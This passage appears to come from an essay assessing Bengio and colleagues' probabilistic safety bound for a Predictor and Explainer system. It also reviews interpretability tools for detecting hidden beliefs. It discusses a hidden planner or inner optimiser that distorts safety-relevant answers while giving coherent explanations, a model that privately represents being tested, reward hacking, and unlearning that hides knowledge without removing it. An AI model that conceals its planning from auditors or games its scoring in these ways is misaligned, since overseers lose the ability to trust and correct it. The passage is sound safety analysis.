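Here the rarity is 33.7. N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm, and K_start measures how much the random starting weights favour those patterns. K_train measures how strongly the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, happen to correlate with danger.

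Suppose these correlations make each of the ten harm-relevant errors three times as easy to find. The bound rises by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still very small. If they make each error 30 times as easy to find, the factor is 5.9 × 10¹⁴ and the bound is about 1.4, which excludes nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues expect K_train to grow with the number of harm-relevant dimensions, not the total number, but a factor of 30 for each of the ten is consistent with that.

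Planning could plausibly create such a correlation. Training may favour networks that contain a planner because planners help predict people. A dangerous Predictor would probably need a planner too. If planners are much more common among trained networks than among random networks with the same loss, dangerous Predictors may be as well, even though nothing in training rewards harm.

The shape of the loss can do more to weaken the protection that many dimensions give. A direction is flat if large errors in it hardly raise the loss, as with questions that rarely appear in training. Predictors in the same band can be much further from the posterior in flat directions than in others. If the ten harm-relevant directions were flat enough that errors in them were typically twice as large as elsewhere, about 0.5% of Predictors would reach the threshold of 0.01. If the errors were three times as large,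 about a third would, and having 10,000 dimensions would offer almost no protection.

Bengio and colleagues recognise both problems. To address flatness, they require a minimum share of training questions to be about the specified harm, which helps only with harms the designers have thought of. For correlations, they suggest comparing Predictors with similar losses and testing whether gradients or other training data can identify the dangerous ones. Researchers could also search narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none in a million attempts would be little evidence for a supposed rate of one in 400 trillion.

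### Beliefs that the system can't put into words

The bound applies whether or not a network's answers match its internal activity, but Bengio and colleagues also reply directly to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Questions in factual form are meant to avoid the answers a human simulator would give. When the Explainer helps with an answer, it must also state the hidden causes the answer relies on. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements, and the final answer depends on them.

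This makes a false explanation hard to maintain. Suppose the Predictor gives a 2% chance of a shortfall, while its explanation gives a 95.5% chance that the clerk hides shortfalls. These figures are inconsistent because an entry by such a clerk leaves the chance of a shortfall close to 10%, and training penalises the inconsistency. To conceal the error, the network would also have to make the clerk seem more honest, which would affect its answers to every other question that depends on the clerk's honesty.

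The protection covers only what the system can express in statements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that internal representations might contain beliefs that never surface through the Explainer. An inner optimiser could still give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that its planning must either appear in the explanations, where an auditor can find it, or cause coordinated departures from the posterior. These departures raise the loss, and the bound is supposed to make them very unlikely. They conclude that their safety guarantee doesn't require solving this problem completely.

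That conclusion is only as strong as the estimates of C_bad and R_shell. The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, which leaves an auditor no explanation to check. An operator could require explanations for every question that affects safety, including the guardrail's own queries, but each answer would then take more computation.

### What interpretability can check today

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity directly, so they might detect beliefs that the Explainer leaves out. This is becoming more necessary for language models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

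Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full account of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. This change is a sensible response to urgent problems, but showing that a Predictor contains no hidden planner would probably require something close to a full account.

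The most relevant tool for detecting a model's unspoken beliefs translates its internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a set of internal numbers in words, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. When they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output never mentioned this. Other methods supported the finding.

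A tool like this could give an auditor explanations of a Predictor's answers that don't come from the Explainer. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training explicitly rewards descriptions only for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not for being faithful or easy to interpret. A description could therefore carry information beyond its plain meaning, as a named variable does when it leaks.

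Probes work best when researchers know what to look for. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly. Goodfire's probes can detect this signal as it happens. Researchers can collect examples of reward hacking, but they have no examples of a Predictor secretly choosing its answers for their effects. They could create some deliberately, but a planner that arose by accident might look different.

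Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons, the basic units of a network, can help an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in fine-tuned language models. Their method compares the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to build the Predictor from an existing language model, so an auditor would have no original to compare it with, except perhaps earlier versions from the same training run. Shone and Dunlap also report that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Correcting a Predictor's bad answers might similarly leave their cause in place.

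Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved "lens" that reveals the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It recovers the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, although they describe the work as preliminary. Such a tool might show that a Predictor represents the owner's reaction when the question is only about the shelves, which would be a good reason to investigate further.

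Researchers disagree about how understandable networks are. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons can now be understood in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier evidence of hopelessly mixed neurons had ordinary causes. Even if this is right, a planner can consist of many neurons that each look harmless, just as four ordinary variables could together search for the wholesaler's most profitable price. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more cautious about monitoring in general. It describes the effectiveness and limits of many techniques as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

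The Sokoban experiments suggest a narrower test that researchers could try now. They could train a small Predictor to forecast players who plan, find the part of it that stores a player's future moves, and overwrite that part. Forecasts about that player should change, but answers about things the player can't affect should not. In the pharmacy, altering the porter's predicted plan should change the forecast of thefts but not the forecast of tomorrow's weather. If the weather forecast also changed, the planner would be influencing answers unrelated to the porter. The test can't detect a planner that nobody has located, and it would miss one that distorts only the forecasts of theft.
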